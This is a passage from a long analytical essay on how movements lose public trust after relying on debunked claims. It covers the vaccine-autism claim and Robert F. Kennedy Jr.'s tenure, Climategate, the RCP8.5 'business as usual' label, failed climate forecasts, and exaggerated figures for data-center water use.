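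That was a reasonable objection to this study. If vaccines seriously harmed one monkey in a hundred, there would be a better than even chance that none of the 63 vaccinated animals was affected. The groups had 12 to 16 monkeys each, not many more than the ten rats in each of Séralini's groups. The Danish studies are much stronger evidence. Still, SafeMinds had chosen this test and helped pay for it, so its response is a good indication of how much evidence it would have needed to change its mind.

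In the earlier updating example, a listener who was 80 percent sure that a source was careful became 33 percent sure after one debunked claim. After a second, the figure would be 6 percent, and after a fourth, about 0.1 percent. But few people kept count this way. Someone who first heard about aluminum in 2025 may never have heard the earlier claims about MMR and mercury, and parents who suspected vaccines for personal reasons could treat each debunked claim as evidence that researchers had tested the wrong ingredient.

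### The split at Autism Speaks

Bob Wright, the head of NBC, and his wife Suzanne founded Autism Speaks in 2005, after doctors diagnosed their grandson with autism. It soon became the largest autism charity in the United States. Its main aims were research, public awareness and help for families, but it also supported further research into vaccines. The Wrights' daughter publicly blamed vaccines for her son's autism.

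Alison Singer, a senior executive at Autism Speaks and the mother of an autistic daughter, had come to think that the question of whether vaccines cause autism had been "asked and answered". She also sat on the federal committee that plans autism research. In January 2009, she resigned from the charity shortly before the committee voted on whether to keep vaccine studies in its plan, because she intended to vote against them. The committee dropped the studies. Singer argued that money spent on repeating the same tests could not go to more promising research.

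A few weeks later, special masters (the judges who hear American vaccine injury claims) rejected the first three autism test cases, which represented the claims of about 5,000 families. That April, Singer and Karen London, also the mother of an autistic child, founded the Autism Science Foundation, which does not fund vaccine research. London's husband Eric, a psychiatrist, left Autism Speaks' scientific committee in June and joined them.

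Because of the borrowed claim, Autism Speaks lost a senior executive and a scientific adviser and gained a new competitor within six months. Both people who left knew the research and agreed with the charity's main purpose. Their resignations fit the simple updating model, which predicts the largest loss of trust among fairly committed friends, though two people are a tiny sample.

The charity Autism Speaks changed its position slowly. For several years it said that vaccines did not explain the rise in autism but might trigger the condition in rare cases. In early 2015, during a measles outbreak that began at Disneyland in California, its chief science officer, Rob Ring, wrote that "Vaccines do not cause autism" and urged parents to have their children fully vaccinated. Some parents who blamed vaccines felt betrayed, but Autism Speaks kept raising money and remained the largest autism charity.

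It is hard to tell how much the episode damaged Autism Speaks among the public. Many autistic adults distrusted it for a different reason. They thought it portrayed them as a tragedy and left them out of its leadership. The charity could give up the vaccine claim and keep its purpose, but each time a claim was debunked, groups like SafeMinds had to find another cause to blame or lose their reason to exist.

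### Kennedy as health secretary

Kennedy's career suggests that audiences do not reliably punish false arguments. In a 2005 article for *Rolling Stone* and *Salon*, Kennedy, then an environmental lawyer, accused the government of hiding evidence about thimerosal. *Salon* soon published several corrections and withdrew the article in 2011. Kennedy later chaired Children's Health Defense, one of the best-known anti-vaccine groups. In February 2025, the Senate confirmed him as health secretary by 52 to 48.

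The debunked claim that vaccines cause autism was a liability for Robert F. Kennedy Jr. even in a friendly Senate, but he had enough other support to be confirmed as health secretary. He had run for president, then endorsed Donald Trump in August 2024 and brought along supporters who cared about chronic disease and processed food as well as vaccines. At his confirmation hearings he denied being anti-vaccine. Bill Cassidy, a Republican senator and physician who was reluctant to support him, said Kennedy had agreed that the CDC would keep its website's statement that vaccines do not cause autism.

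In June 2025, he fired all 17 members of the CDC's vaccine advisory committee. On 19 November, the agency rewrote its page on autism. The old heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", stayed up with an asterisk and a note that it remained because of the agreement with Cassidy. The text beneath contradicted it. *Let's Talk About the CDC's Warning on Vaccine Safety* (Pezzulo, 2026) quotes the page's claim that "studies have not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism".

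No study can rule out an effect of every possible size, so by this standard nobody could call anything harmless. The page's narrower point was partly right, because researchers have studied MMR much more than some of the vaccines babies get in their first months. But several of those vaccines contain aluminum, and the Danish study of 1.2 million children had covered them.

A change in policy followed in January 2026, when Kennedy's department cut the number of diseases for which it recommends universal childhood vaccination from 17 to 11. The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups had already sued over his handling of vaccine policy, and Techdirt's *U.S. District Court Issues Preliminary Injunction Against RFK, HHS* (2026) describes how a federal judge blocked the changes in March. The plaintiffs relied on the law that governs how agencies make decisions, so they could win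 if Kennedy had skipped required steps, whether or not the judge thought vaccines were safe.

On 10 August, Trump signed an order that called for doctors to give children's vaccines at separate visits and to split MMR into three shots, much as Wakefield recommended in 1998. The Associated Press's *Trump signs order calling for spacing out childhood vaccines* (2026) points out that the separate vaccines aren't available in the United States, and that children can catch a disease while they wait for the next visit.

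In April 2025, Kennedy promised to find the causes of autism by that September. He was health secretary, believed that vaccines were a cause, and had a large budget and a president who shared his suspicions. *RFK Jr. Seeks To Peek at Americans' Medical Records* (Seitz and Tahir, 2026) reports that he wanted access to the records of millions of people. *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) reports that almost a year after the deadline, the research had still produced no evidence against vaccines. Helen Tager-Flusberg, who leads a coalition of autism scientists, compared the secrecy of the research to that of the Manhattan Project.

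This did not make him more cautious in public. In September 2026, Kennedy gave the main speech at the Children's Health Defense conference and told the audience that they had a friend in Trump's White House (PBS News, *RFK Jr. speaks at conference for anti-vaccine group he founded*, 2026). *Whopper of the Week* (2026), an opinion piece by Defend Public Health, a group that opposes him, says he praised Wakefield for "courageously" raising questions about vaccines. The next month, *US health secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries* (Aboulenein, 2026) reported a department-wide effort to document health problems after vaccination.

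Kennedy's political position looked secure that October. Owens (2026), in *"Zero" indication that Kennedy is planning a post-midterm departure*, reported that Trump supported him and that vaccine policy wasn't affecting the closest midterm races. But the White House had earlier told officials to avoid heated talk about vaccines because it might lose Republicans votes. Kennedy hadn't achieved much of what the movement wanted. Vaccine ingredients hadn't changed, manufacturers were still protected from most lawsuits, and courts had put several of his main policies on hold. Some of his allies were disappointed, and one prominent adviser resigned, reportedly over the lack of progress on food.

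Republicans lost both houses of Congress in November. Within days, Democrats were telling Kennedy to resign or expect to testify (Ludwig, 2026, *Democrats to RFK Jr.: Resign Now or Be Prepared to Testify*). They will control the committees from January 2027 and can call him as often as they like. By Owens' account, the economy and foreign affairs dominated the campaign, so the loss isn't good evidence that voters punished Republicans for the vaccine claim.

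### Who trusts whom

American belief in the claim grew after the *Lancet* retracted the paper. Gallup found that 6 percent of Americans thought vaccines cause autism in 2015 and 13 percent did in 2024, before Kennedy took office. The share who said vaccines do not cause autism fell from 41 to 36 percent, and about half were unsure both times. In a 2025 poll by KFF, a health research organization, about a quarter said it was definitely or probably true that MMR causes autism, though few of them said definitely.

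Most of the recent change in attitudes to vaccination has been among Republicans. Between 2019 and 2024, the share of Republicans who told Gallup that it was extremely important for parents to vaccinate their children fell from 52 to 26 percent, while the share of Democrats fell from 67 to 63 percent. No new evidence about autism appeared in those years that could explain the gap. But the Covid pandemic brought lockdowns, vaccine mandates and bitter arguments about both, and many Republicans came to distrust health officials. That distrust probably made the old claim about autism more believable, even though the case for it had become weaker.

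But the claim was never popular enough to explain Kennedy's rise. Seitz and Armour report that Trump's pollsters warned that anti-vaccine rhetoric could hurt Republicans in the midterms. It seems many voters could reject what Kennedy said about vaccines and still want him in office for other reasons, as Trump's supporters did with Trump's claims in the fact-checking experiments.

The CDC lost trust after Kennedy took charge of it. By adopting the claim that vaccines cause autism, which it had rejected for decades, the agency lost supporters without winning over its critics. In September 2023, 63 percent of Americans told KFF that they trusted the CDC at least a fair amount for information about vaccines. By January 2026, only 47 percent did. Trust had been slipping before Kennedy arrived, but in the last few months before the January 2026 poll it fell sharply among Democrats, who used to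 be the agency's strongest supporters. Trust among Republicans did not rise enough to make up for it.

People turned to other experts. In a late 2025 survey, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked Americans whom they would believe if the CDC and the American Medical Association gave conflicting advice about vaccines. Thirty-five percent chose the AMA, and 16 percent chose the CDC.

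The claim damaged the movement's standing among experts early on and continued to do so. Wakefield lost his medical license and the support of most of his co-authors. Susan Monarez, then the CDC's director, said Kennedy fired her in August 2025 because she would not approve vaccine recommendations in advance, and several senior officials resigned in protest. The Autism Science Foundation said it was "appalled" by the new web page. The American Academy of Pediatrics publishes its own vaccine schedule, and groups of states now issue recommendations without waiting for the CDC.

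The lost trust didn't keep Kennedy out of office, but it limits what he can do, because states decide which vaccines schoolchildren must have and doctors decide what to advise parents. The American Public Health Association was still fighting the schedule changes in court in October 2026, and Law360's *State Coalition Can Pursue Challenge To HHS Vax Overhaul* reports that a judge in California let a group of states continue a separate case. A health secretary whom experts trusted could have changed the schedule with much less resistance.

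The share of American kindergartners with both doses of MMR fell from 95 percent in 2019–20 to 92.5 percent in 2024–25, though the pandemic interrupted routine vaccination and may account for some of the decline. In 2025, the United States had more than 2,200 measles cases, the most since 1992, and three people died.

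## Climate advocacy, the leaked emails and the worst-case scenario

The climate movement has an advantage over the campaigns against nuclear power, GM crops and vaccines, because nearly all relevant experts accept its main claim that people are warming the planet by burning fossil fuels. Climate campaigners take most of their facts from those experts, so they also suffer when the public stops trusting climate scientists. In 2009, opponents falsely accused leading researchers of fraud. In 2026, opponents used a real mistake by many researchers and campaigners, who had described a worst-case scenario as the likely future.

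### What the emails contained

In November 2009, about three weeks before a UN climate conference in Copenhagen, someone broke into a server at the University of East Anglia's Climatic Research Unit in Britain. More than a thousand emails and other documents soon appeared online. Critics quoted a few of them as proof that scientists had exaggerated global warming, suppressed research they disliked and agreed to delete messages. They called the affair "Climategate".

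In the most famous email, the unit's director, Phil Jones, mentioned a "trick" to "hide the decline". The decline was in temperatures estimated from tree rings, which researchers use to study the climate of past centuries. The rings of some northern trees suggest a cooling since about 1960 that thermometers did not record. For the cover of a 1999 report, Jones had drawn a graph that replaced this misleading end of the tree-ring record with thermometer readings, without marking where one stopped and the other began.

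The main British inquiry, led by the former civil servant Muir Russell, reported in July 2010. It did not doubt the scientists' honesty and found no evidence that undermined the conclusions of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research. But it called the graph misleading and criticized a pattern of "failing to display the proper degree of openness". Jones had asked colleagues to delete emails about an IPCC report, and the university had mishandled requests for information. Pennsylvania State University cleared Michael Mann, the American scientist whose method Jones had mentioned.

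The accusation of fraud was therefore false, though the complaint about secrecy was fair. By the time the Russell inquiry reported, the accusation had been in the news for eight months. Jones had stepped down during the investigation. He and other scientists received death threats, and he said he had thought about suicide. US Senator James Inhofe had called for a criminal investigation of 17 climate scientists.

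### Who lost trust in climate scientists

*Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues, 2012) reports a survey of 1,001 American adults taken around New Year 2010. Only 29 percent had heard of the emails, and about 25 percent had followed the story at least a little. Of those who had followed it, 53 percent said it made them trust climate scientists less, 43 percent said it made no difference, and 5 percent said it made them trust the scientists more. About 13 percent of all respondents therefore reported losing trust.

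Nearly all of the loss of trust was among conservatives. Of the people who had followed the story, 80 percent of conservatives said they trusted climate scientists less, compared with 9 percent of liberals. A strongly individualistic outlook predicted the loss even better than calling oneself a conservative. Fewer than 300 people in the survey had followed the story, so these groups were small, but sampling error can't explain a 71-point gap.

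Respondents had to judge how the news had affected them, which they may do badly. Someone who had never trusted climate scientists could still answer "much less trust" to express a low opinion of them. The survey is therefore better evidence of who welcomed the accusation than of how many people changed their minds because of it.

The result doesn't necessarily contradict the prediction that friends should lose more trust than skeptics, because many conservatives trusted scientists beforehand. In the fall of 2008, about 83 percent of Americans trusted scientists as a source of information on global warming, and roughly 40 percent called themselves conservative. Even if everyone who distrusted scientists had been conservative, more than half of conservatives would still have trusted them. So some of the people who lost trust may have been fairly sympathetic before.

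The prediction also assumes that listeners believe the source made an error. Among people who had followed the emails, 69 percent agreed that scientists had changed their results to make warming look worse. But liberals who thought critics had quoted the emails out of context saw no error to hold against the scientists.

Another poll offers less support for the prediction. Jon Krosnick, a political psychologist at Stanford, told the university's Woods Institute (2009), which helped pay for the poll, that the share of Americans who believed in global warming had fallen from 80 to 75 percent in a year. The whole drop came from the minority who already distrusted climate scientists. Together, the two polls suggest that people mostly used the scandal to confirm what they already suspected, at least while the truth of the accusation was still in dispute.

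### Television weathercasters

Weathercasters are often the only people in an American television newsroom with scientific training, and 56 percent of Americans trusted them for information about global warming. For *"Climategate" Undermined Belief in Global Warming Among Many American TV Meteorologists*, Maibach, Witte and Wilson (2011) surveyed 571 weathercasters six to ten weeks after the story of the leaked emails broke. More than three quarters had followed the story, about three times the share of the public.

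Of the weathercasters who had followed the story, 42 percent said it made them more certain that global warming was not happening, 56 percent said it had no effect, and 2 percent said it made them more certain that warming was happening. The share who moved toward doubt was 57 percent among conservatives, 43 percent among moderates and 15 percent among liberals. It was 74 percent among those who already thought warming wasn't happening, and 25 percent even among those who thought it was.

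Weathercasters with the strictest certification reacted much like those with none, after the researchers controlled for politics and existing beliefs. Training in weather forecasting evidently didn't help people judge an accusation about tree rings, so a movement can't assume that every technically trained audience will recognize a false charge.

The effect on weathercasters probably didn't last. In early 2010, 54 percent of those surveyed said global warming was happening. By 2017, more than 90 percent said the climate was changing, though the question was worded differently.

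### How long the damage lasted

Pew Research Center (2026) lists the results of a question it asked by telephone for more than a decade, about whether there is solid evidence that the Earth has been getting warmer:

| Date of poll | Americans who said yes |
|---|---|
| April 2008 | 71% |
| 30 September to 4 October 2009 | 57% |
| *November 2009: emails published* | |
| October 2010 | 59% |
| February to March 2011 | 58% |
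| October 2012 | 67% |
| February to March 2014 | 61% |
| June 2017 | 74% |

The big drop came before anyone had read the emails. Leiserowitz and colleagues happened to find a drop of the same size, from 71 to 57 percent, but between the fall of 2008 and the start of 2010. Anyone who saw only their two surveys could easily have blamed the emails for all 14 points.

They discuss several other causes themselves. Unemployment rose from 6.6 percent in October 2008 to about 10 percent a year later, and people who fear for their jobs worry less about distant dangers. North American newspapers were publishing about a third as much about global warming as at their 2007 peak. At most, the emails deepened the decline or delayed the recovery.

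The evidence on trust is less consistent. The share of Americans who trusted scientists on global warming fell by 9 points between the two surveys, to 74 percent, and was 76 percent in May 2011. Leiserowitz and colleagues also mention two polls from late 2009, taken two weeks apart with identical questions, in which trust in what scientists say about the environment differed by 11 points. That looks like a sudden loss, although different pollsters ran the polls. But *Trust in Scientists*, by Stanford University's Political Psychology Research Group, reports that 72 percent of Americans had at least moderate trust in scientists on the environment in 2006, and 74 percent did in 2020. Any sharp drop in the winter of 2009 had therefore disappeared by 2020.

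Most people never heard the story or soon forgot it. In June 2010, about a third of Americans remembered something about the emails, but 71 percent of those couldn't recall any details. Only 9 percent of Americans said the affair showed that climate scientists should not be trusted. A study of Google searches by William Anderegg and Gregory Goldsmith, described in The Week's *What impact did 'Climategate' have on public opinion?*, also found that interest in the scandal faded quickly.

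In Britain, where the leak happened, the share of people who called climate change a serious problem needing immediate action fell from 37 percent in 2008 to 27 percent in 2012, according to YouGov (2013). Concern dropped most between 2009 and 2010. Britain was also in a deep recession at the time, so the same doubt about the cause applies.

That winter, the IPCC was also criticized for a real error. In 2007, it had reported that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, which was far too early. It had taken the claim from the conservation group WWF, which had taken it from a magazine article. When an Indian government report disagreed in 2009, the IPCC's chairman dismissed it as "voodoo science", and the IPCC expressed regret two months later. The error did about as little damage as the false accusation of fraud. In the June 2010 survey, 13 percent of Americans said that IPCC reports should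 not be trusted, and 9 percent distrusted climate scientists because of the emails.

The leak probably had little effect on policy, too. The Copenhagen conference did not produce a binding treaty, and the US Senate never passed the climate bill that the House had approved in June 2009, but that bill was already in trouble before the leak, as the Senate fought over health care. In 2015, nearly every country adopted the Paris Agreement.

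Americans' views on climate change now divide mainly by party. Branch reports in *The latest Pew Research Center survey on climate change* that in March 2026 three quarters of Democrats but only 21 percent of Republicans thought human activity was the main cause of warming. An earlier Pew report, quoted in The Spokesman-Review, found that the partisan gap in trust in scientists had widened greatly since Covid. The emails may have contributed to conservative distrust, but the pandemic and years of party conflict make it impossible to say how much.

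### What RCP8.5 assumed

Nobody knows how much carbon dioxide people will emit over the rest of the century, so climate researchers run their models on several hypothetical futures, called scenarios. In 2011, they adopted a set of four, known as representative concentration pathways, or RCPs. The number in each name is the extra heating from greenhouse gases in 2100, in watts per square meter of the Earth's surface. RCP8.5 was the highest.

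RCP8.5 was a baseline scenario, which assumed no policies to limit climate change. In the scenario, the population grew quickly, clean energy stayed expensive, and by 2100 coal use had risen about fivefold and carbon dioxide emissions had tripled. When oil ran short, people made vehicle fuel from coal. In 2013, the IPCC estimated that in the last two decades of the century such a world would be about 4.3°C warmer than before industrialization, with a likely range of 3.2 to 5.4°C.

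These assumptions seemed less strange in 2011. Over the previous ten years, carbon dioxide emissions had risen by 30 percent and coal use by nearly 50 percent (McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather, *Factcheck*, 2026). Even so, the modelers had deliberately chosen a high scenario, at about the 90th percentile of published baselines.

### How the high-end case became "business as usual"

Baseline scenarios, which assume no climate policy, covered a wide range of futures, some with total emissions as low as those in RCP4.5, so no single baseline was a forecast of what would happen if governments did nothing. But climate modelers had only four pathways to run. Researchers who wanted to compare a world that acted on climate change with one that didn't often chose the lowest and the highest, and many papers called the highest "business as usual".

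The people who built the scenarios and those who used them also worked in separate fields. In 2007, to save time, energy modelers agreed to supply the emissions figures first and the full social and economic stories later. Gavin Schmidt, who directs a NASA climate institute, explains in *Scenarios, schmenarios…* (2026) that a climate model needs only the emissions or the resulting concentrations of gases, so its users had little reason to ask how much coal use the scenarios assumed. High emissions were also convenient because a large change in the climate is easier to distinguish from ordinary variation in the weather.

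Calling RCP8.5 "business as usual" was a weak argument. Nobody had shown that emissions would follow RCP8.5 without new policies, and the scenario's designers had never said so. *On the death of RCP8.5*, by Hausfather, Peters and Forster, puts the average of the baseline scenarios at about 3.5°C of warming by 2100, roughly 1°C less than RCP8.5. People who used RCP8.5 as the baseline overstated the danger of inaction. They also risked later giving climate policy and cheap clean energy too much credit, because expected warming has fallen by 1.7°C when measured against RCP8.5 but by only about 0.7°C against the average baseline.

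### The dispute among scientists

In 2017, Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi argued that a fivefold rise in coal use was "exceptionally unlikely" and might need more coal than anyone could profitably mine. Two years later, Ritchie and Zeke Hausfather wrote that about 3°C of warming was the new business as usual. In January 2020, Hausfather and Glen Peters asked researchers in *Nature* to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely one.

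Later in 2020, Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended the scenario by showing that total global carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 were within 1 percent of the total in RCP8.5. This was a weak defense of the label, because the four pathways differ little in their first 15 years, even though they differ widely by 2100. Fossil fuel emissions had also begun to level off. Over the past decade, global emissions have stayed closer to RCP4.5 than to RCP8.5.

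A better defense is that planners need to study bad outcomes even if they are unlikely. Warming may release carbon dioxide and methane from soils and thawing ground, and the climate may be more sensitive than it is in the models, so lower emissions could still lead to as much warming as the models project for RCP8.5. Schmidt adds that even under RCP8.5, simulations of the Greenland ice sheet showed slower melting than had actually occurred. These are good reasons to use the scenario as a stress test, but they don't justify calling it business as usual.

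The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., who has long criticized how researchers used RCP8.5, also accepts using extreme scenarios to explore what might happen. He and Schmidt disagree mainly about how much harm the misuse did. Schmidt considers it a minor problem for climate modelers, though he concedes that banks and consultants treated projections as predictions and that people planning for climate change often assumed one pathway was the most likely.

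Some popular writers corrected themselves. David Wallace-Wells had become famous with *The Uninhabitable Earth*, a magazine article and later a book that drew heavily on high-emissions projections. According to Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts climate skeptics, he wrote an article after the 2019 argument about business as usual explaining that the future didn't look as bad as it once had. The IPCC wrote in 2021 that recent changes in the energy industry made such high emissions unlikely, but this was deep inside a very long report.

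### The paper of April 2026 and Trump's post

Climate modelers replace their scenarios every several years. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, published by Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues on 7 April 2026, presents the next set. It states that emissions as high as those in RCP8.5's successor "have become implausible" because of cheaper renewable energy, climate policies and the recent trend in emissions. It also calls plausibility "a subjective judgment" and doesn't assign a probability to any scenario.

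On 16 May, President Trump wrote "GOOD RIDDANCE!" on social media and said the UN's top climate committee had just admitted that its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" He also accused Democrats of using climate activism to scare Americans. Fox News and other conservative outlets spread the story, and the *Australian* reported that scientists had "quietly scrapped" their apocalyptic forecasts.

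The IPCC replied, correctly, that it had not written the paper and did not own the scenarios. That probably wouldn't have satisfied anyone who remembered that the IPCC had used RCP8.5 and its successor prominently in two major reports. Researchers had published the new scenarios openly after several rounds of review, and Eos, an Earth science magazine, reported that scientists considered the change neither new nor controversial.

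The scientists didn't entirely agree about what had gone wrong. Chris Smith, who co-wrote the paper, told McSweeney and colleagues that RCP8.5 had been a plausible future in 2010 and that the world had since made it implausible by curbing the growth of emissions. Hausfather and colleagues wrote that a tripling of emissions may never have been particularly plausible, but that a doubling was possible. Pielke argued that no scenario needing five times the proven coal reserves was ever plausible. If Smith is right, scientists updated a reasonable scenario because the world had changed. On the other two accounts, many researchers relied for years on a scenario that was doubtful from the start.

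The new scenarios don't remove the danger. The highest one assumes that governments repeal existing climate policies and that clean energy spreads more slowly. Early calculations gave these results:

| Scenario | Main assumption | Warming by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| RCP8.5 | No climate policy, five times as much coal | About 4.5°C |
| Average of older baselines | No climate policy | About 3.5°C |
| New High | Existing policies repealed | About 3.3°C (2.5 to 4.4°C) |
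| New Medium | Current policies continue | About 2.8°C (2.1 to 3.7°C) |

Warming also continues after 2100, and Hausfather and colleagues expect the new High scenario to roughly match the old RCP8.5 warming by 2150. In the same paper, even the lowest new scenario now passes the Paris Agreement's 1.5°C target before temperatures fall again, which Trump didn't mention.

### What the public made of it

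The most useful surveys were taken shortly before Trump's post, so they can't measure its effect, but they provide a baseline for judging whether trust fell afterward. *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026), by climate communication researchers at Yale and George Mason universities, surveyed 1,068 adults between 17 and 26 April, about three weeks before the post. Sixty-eight percent thought global warming was happening, and 54 percent knew that most scientists agreed. In a Pew Research Center survey in March, 25 percent said climate scientists had too much influence on policy debates, up from 22 percent in 2021.

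One poll, conducted between 13 and 18 May, did overlap with the post. Verasight's *Nearly half of Americans don't trust President Trump at all* (2026) reports that 49 percent of Americans said they did not trust Trump at all as a source of information about climate risk, and only 24 percent trusted him to some degree. He probably persuaded few people who weren't already on his side. Many Americans may also have missed the argument, since only 39 percent told the Yale and George Mason researchers that they came across global warming in the media at least once a month.

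The exaggeration has had a clearer effect on the government. In May 2025, Trump signed an executive order on scientific standards that listed federal agencies' use of RCP8.5 as an example of misleading science. The order correctly stated that scientists had warned against presenting the scenario as likely, so critics of climate policy could quote climate scientists against government reports that relied on it. But the administration wanted to undo climate policy anyway and would surely have found other grounds.

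### Predicted catastrophes that did not happen

The RCP8.5 scenario runs to 2100, but some other alarming predictions can already be checked. In *Apocalypse now?* (2021), Rode and Fischbeck collected 79 predictions of climate catastrophe made since the first Earth Day in 1970. By the end of 2020, the dates of 48 had passed without the catastrophe. About 43 percent of the predictions gave a date without mentioning uncertainty.

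Scientists acknowledged uncertainty in 81 percent of their forecasts, while non-scientists did so in fewer than half. But forecasts that stated a date without uncertainty turned up more often in internet searches, so the public was more likely to see them. This might partly reflect who made them. The future King Charles III, who made such forecasts more than once, would appear in more search results than an atmospheric physicist regardless of what either said.

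David Rode, quoted in Carnegie Mellon University's *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), warned that repeated forecast failures can undermine trust in the underlying science. Paul Fischbeck compared the forecasters to the boy who cried wolf. Their study counted forecasts and search results but did not ask anyone about trust, so it tested neither claim. The tornado research makes their worry plausible, since people exposed to more false alarms seem to have responded less to real warnings. But the effect may not carry over to climate forecasts, because tornado warnings all come from one official source and most people would struggle to name a single climate forecast from 1990.

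It also isn't always clear whether a forecast has failed. Prince Charles warned of "irretrievable ecosystem collapse" unless people acted in time. When such a deadline passes, the forecast may mean only that collapse has become unavoidable, which nobody can directly observe. Because such a warning is hard to refute, it is also a poor argument.

Rode and Fischbeck looked only for forecasts of catastrophe, so their collection is weak evidence about climate science as a whole. Hausfather and colleagues examined 17 older projections of global temperature and found that 14 were consistent with what happened, once they allowed for differences between assumed and actual emissions. A campaigner could have quoted those projections instead of the catastrophic forecasts.

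### Who made the errors and who corrected them

| Episode | What was wrong | Who spread it | Who corrected it | Time to correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked emails | A false accusation of fraud, though the secrecy was real | Opponents and the press | Official inquiries | About 8 months |
| Himalayan glaciers | A false date | WWF, then the IPCC | Glaciologists, then the IPCC | Nearly 3 years |
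| RCP8.5 | A high-end scenario described as the likely one | Researchers, campaigners, banks and consultants | Other climate and energy researchers | 6 to 9 years |

Climate scientists could have prevented some of the trouble over the emails by sharing their data and labeling the graph properly, but they could not have prevented the accusation of fraud. Their innocence did little to protect them while the inquiries were under way. A movement that never uses a bad argument will still be accused of using one, so it can't treat every fall in trust as the result of its own carelessness.

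The mistake over RCP8.5 was avoidable, and it took much longer to fix. Part of the delay came from how rarely modelers replace their scenarios, which Schmidt thinks they should update every year. But researchers could have stopped calling RCP8.5 "business as usual" without waiting for new scenarios, and some kept using the phrase after the 2020 article in *Nature*.

In the experiments, scientists who volunteered doubts about their work didn't lose trust. The field did correct itself on RCP8.5, but Trump still presented the correction as a confession, even though his own executive order had credited scientists with the warning only a year earlier. Part of the difficulty was that most of the people who corrected the label had not spread it. Hausfather and Peters could point to what they had written in 2020, but a campaigner still quoting RCP8.5 as the expected future in 2026 could not claim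 credit for the pair's honesty.

Thomas Fuller, a critic who had complained about the label for years, was more generous than Trump. He commented under Schmidt's post that the corrections should have come much sooner, but then proposed a toast to RCP8.5 for alarming people early enough to help prevent it.

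## Data center water use and the opposition to AI

Many opponents of AI say that it wastes water. AI runs in data centers, large buildings full of computers that also deliver most of the internet, and many of them use water for cooling. Some popular figures for their water use are far too high. The most famous one, in Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, was a thousand times too high until Hao corrected it in December 2025. Eleven months later, American voters rejected data centers in nearly every local ballot measure on them. Prominent AI risk groups had mostly avoided the water claim, but they share some allies with the people who made it.

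### How a data center uses water

Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat. A fan can cool a laptop, but the largest data centers use as much electricity as a city and need stronger cooling. In many of them, water absorbs the heat and then evaporates outdoors. Each liter that evaporates carries away roughly two thirds of a kilowatt-hour of heat. A data center running at 100 megawatts produces 2.4 million kilowatt-hours of heat a day, so if it relied entirely on evaporation, it would lose about 3.6 million liters of water a day, or nearly a million gallons.

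Operators can use less water by chilling and recirculating it, or by cooling with air, but both methods usually take more electricity. In June 2026, Microsoft's chief executive compared a modern data center's water use to that of a single restaurant. In *Improving "water efficiency" of data centres is a red herring*, a post for the journal Water Alternatives, Sameer Shah quotes the comparison and objects that it may mislead people about the water used elsewhere. Most American power plants boil water to spin turbines and lose some of it, and water also evaporates from the reservoirs behind hydroelectric dams. On average, only about 15 percent of the water that AI consumes in the United States evaporates at the data center, according to a study discussed by Masley (2025) in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*. A data center that switches to air cooling may therefore move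 some of its water use to a power plant, unless it runs on wind or solar power.

Much of the confusion comes from two meanings of "use". A power plant withdraws all the water it takes from a river, but consumes only the part it doesn't return. A University of California, Riverside study projected that AI would withdraw between 4.2 and 6.6 billion cubic meters of water worldwide in 2027 but consume only 0.38 to 0.60 billion, about 9 percent as much.

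### From a prompt to a golf course

According to a popular statistic, a chatbot uses a bottle of water, about 500 milliliters, to answer one prompt. In *Data Centers Are Fine, Actually* (Bateman and Masley, 2026), a podcast episode from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Masley says that the researcher behind the estimate has abandoned it and now accepts that current models use about 30 times less. That would be about 17 milliliters. In 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a figure of about 0.3 milliliters without explaining what it covered.

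Someone who sends 50 prompts a day, at 17 milliliters each, uses 0.85 liters of water. The average American's way of life uses about 422 gallons (1,600 liters) a day, mostly on farms and in factories and power plants, according to a post by Masley that Willison quotes in *The AI water issue is fake*. The prompts add about 0.05 percent to that, and adding 1 percent would take more than 900 prompts a day.

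Small amounts of water do add up in a data center that serves millions of people. Google's data center in Iowa uses about a billion gallons a year, possibly more than any other in the world. The table compares that figure with those for the prompts and for Maricopa County, Arizona, a desert county that includes Phoenix and has attracted many data centers.

| Use | Gallons a year |
|---|---|
| 50 prompts a day at 0.3 milliliters each | 1.4 |
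| 50 prompts a day at 17 milliliters each | 82 |
| One American's total consumption | 154,000 |
| All data centers in Maricopa County (2025 estimate) | 905 million |
| Google's data center in Iowa | 1 billion |
| Golf courses in Maricopa County | 29 billion |
| Everything in Maricopa County | 777 billion |

Data centers account for 0.12 percent of the county's water use, and golf courses use about 32 times as much. The comparison slightly favors data centers, because they mostly need treated city water, while golf courses can use recycled wastewater. Data centers accounted for about 0.2 percent of U.S. freshwater consumption in 2023. That share has probably grown since, but even if it were several times larger, data centers would not be a leading cause of water shortages nationwide.

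### Where the concern is sound

National averages are a poor guide to data centers' water use in a particular town. Even before the recent AI boom, about a fifth of American data centers drew on watersheds under moderate or high stress. The Aula Fellowship points out in *Climate Claims in Data Center Politics* (2026), a reference sheet that defends the concern about water, that evaporated water eventually falls as rain, but usually somewhere else. Data centers use about 10 percent of the water in Loudoun County, Virginia, which has more of them than anywhere else in the world. In The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, Google used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021.

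Utilities also have to plan for the hottest days, when data centers need the most cooling and everyone else wants more water. Google had permission to draw nearly 4 million gallons a day in The Dalles, but used about 750,000 on average. Critics greatly exaggerate yearly use when they multiply the daily maximum by 365, but defenders who mention only the yearly total leave out the pipes and treatment plants that a town may need for a few hot weeks. In one Georgia community, data centers hastened the construction of a treatment plant, and residents paid some of the cost through their water bills. Masley knows of no other place in the country where data centers have raised water bills.

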